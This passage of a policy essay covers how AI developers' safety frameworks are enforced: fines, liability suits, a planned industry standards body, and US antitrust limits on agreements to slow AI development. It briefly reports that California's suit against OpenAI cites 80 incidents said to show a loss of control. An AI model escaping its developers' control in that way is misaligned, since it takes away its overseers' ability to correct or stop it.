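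Fines for breaking a company's own framework can also encourage vague commitments, because a developer with detailed commitments has more ways to violate them than one that "may consider" acting. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation in California. Minimum requirements in the law would reduce this incentive. An audit would also need to check the documents that staff use, because a company's compliance framework may be separate from its main safety policy, as Anthropic's is.

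Courts can punish harm even when a framework doesn't forbid it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to stop ChatGPT's development until a third party approves its guardrails. As thezvi reports, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harms they could afford to pay for. It is less effective against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and the courts might not survive to order payment.

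Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Common definitions would make it easier to compare developers and harder for one to lower a threshold quietly. But if the developers control the body, they could agree on standards they already meet. The plan also leaves out xAI and Meta, and competition from a developer outside the body could still give members a reason to relax their rules.

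### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Anthropic attributes its change of policy to a collective action problem. Developers could address this problem by agreeing that each will wait if the others do, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States.

Holland & Knight, a US law firm, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output only to restrict competition, courts treat the agreement as illegal regardless of its effects. For restraints that are part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise among rivals to develop AI more slowly could look like a limit on output, in which case a good safety argument would probably not make it legal.

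Safety may not count for much under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. AI developers who argued that racing makes their products dangerous would have to explain why their case was different.

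The antitrust risk of an agreement between developers depends on its wording and substance. The risk is lower if they jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, but not to a general slowdown. A shared rule that no model may advance past a certain capability without agreed safeguards carries a risk somewhere between the two, and a company that adopted it could be sued by customers as well as the government.

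Amodei has asked for government mediation or waivers of competition law. Congress could also write the milestone into law, which would bind every developer without an agreement among them. Companies may lobby together for such a law. They can also bring in embedded evaluators without coordinating with anyone, which is one reason that remedy has progressed fastest.

A developer can still slow down alone. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Because of the legal concerns, he asked Anthropic to do this without announcing or promising it. A company that did so would probably stay within the law, but outsiders couldn't hold it to a plan it never announced.
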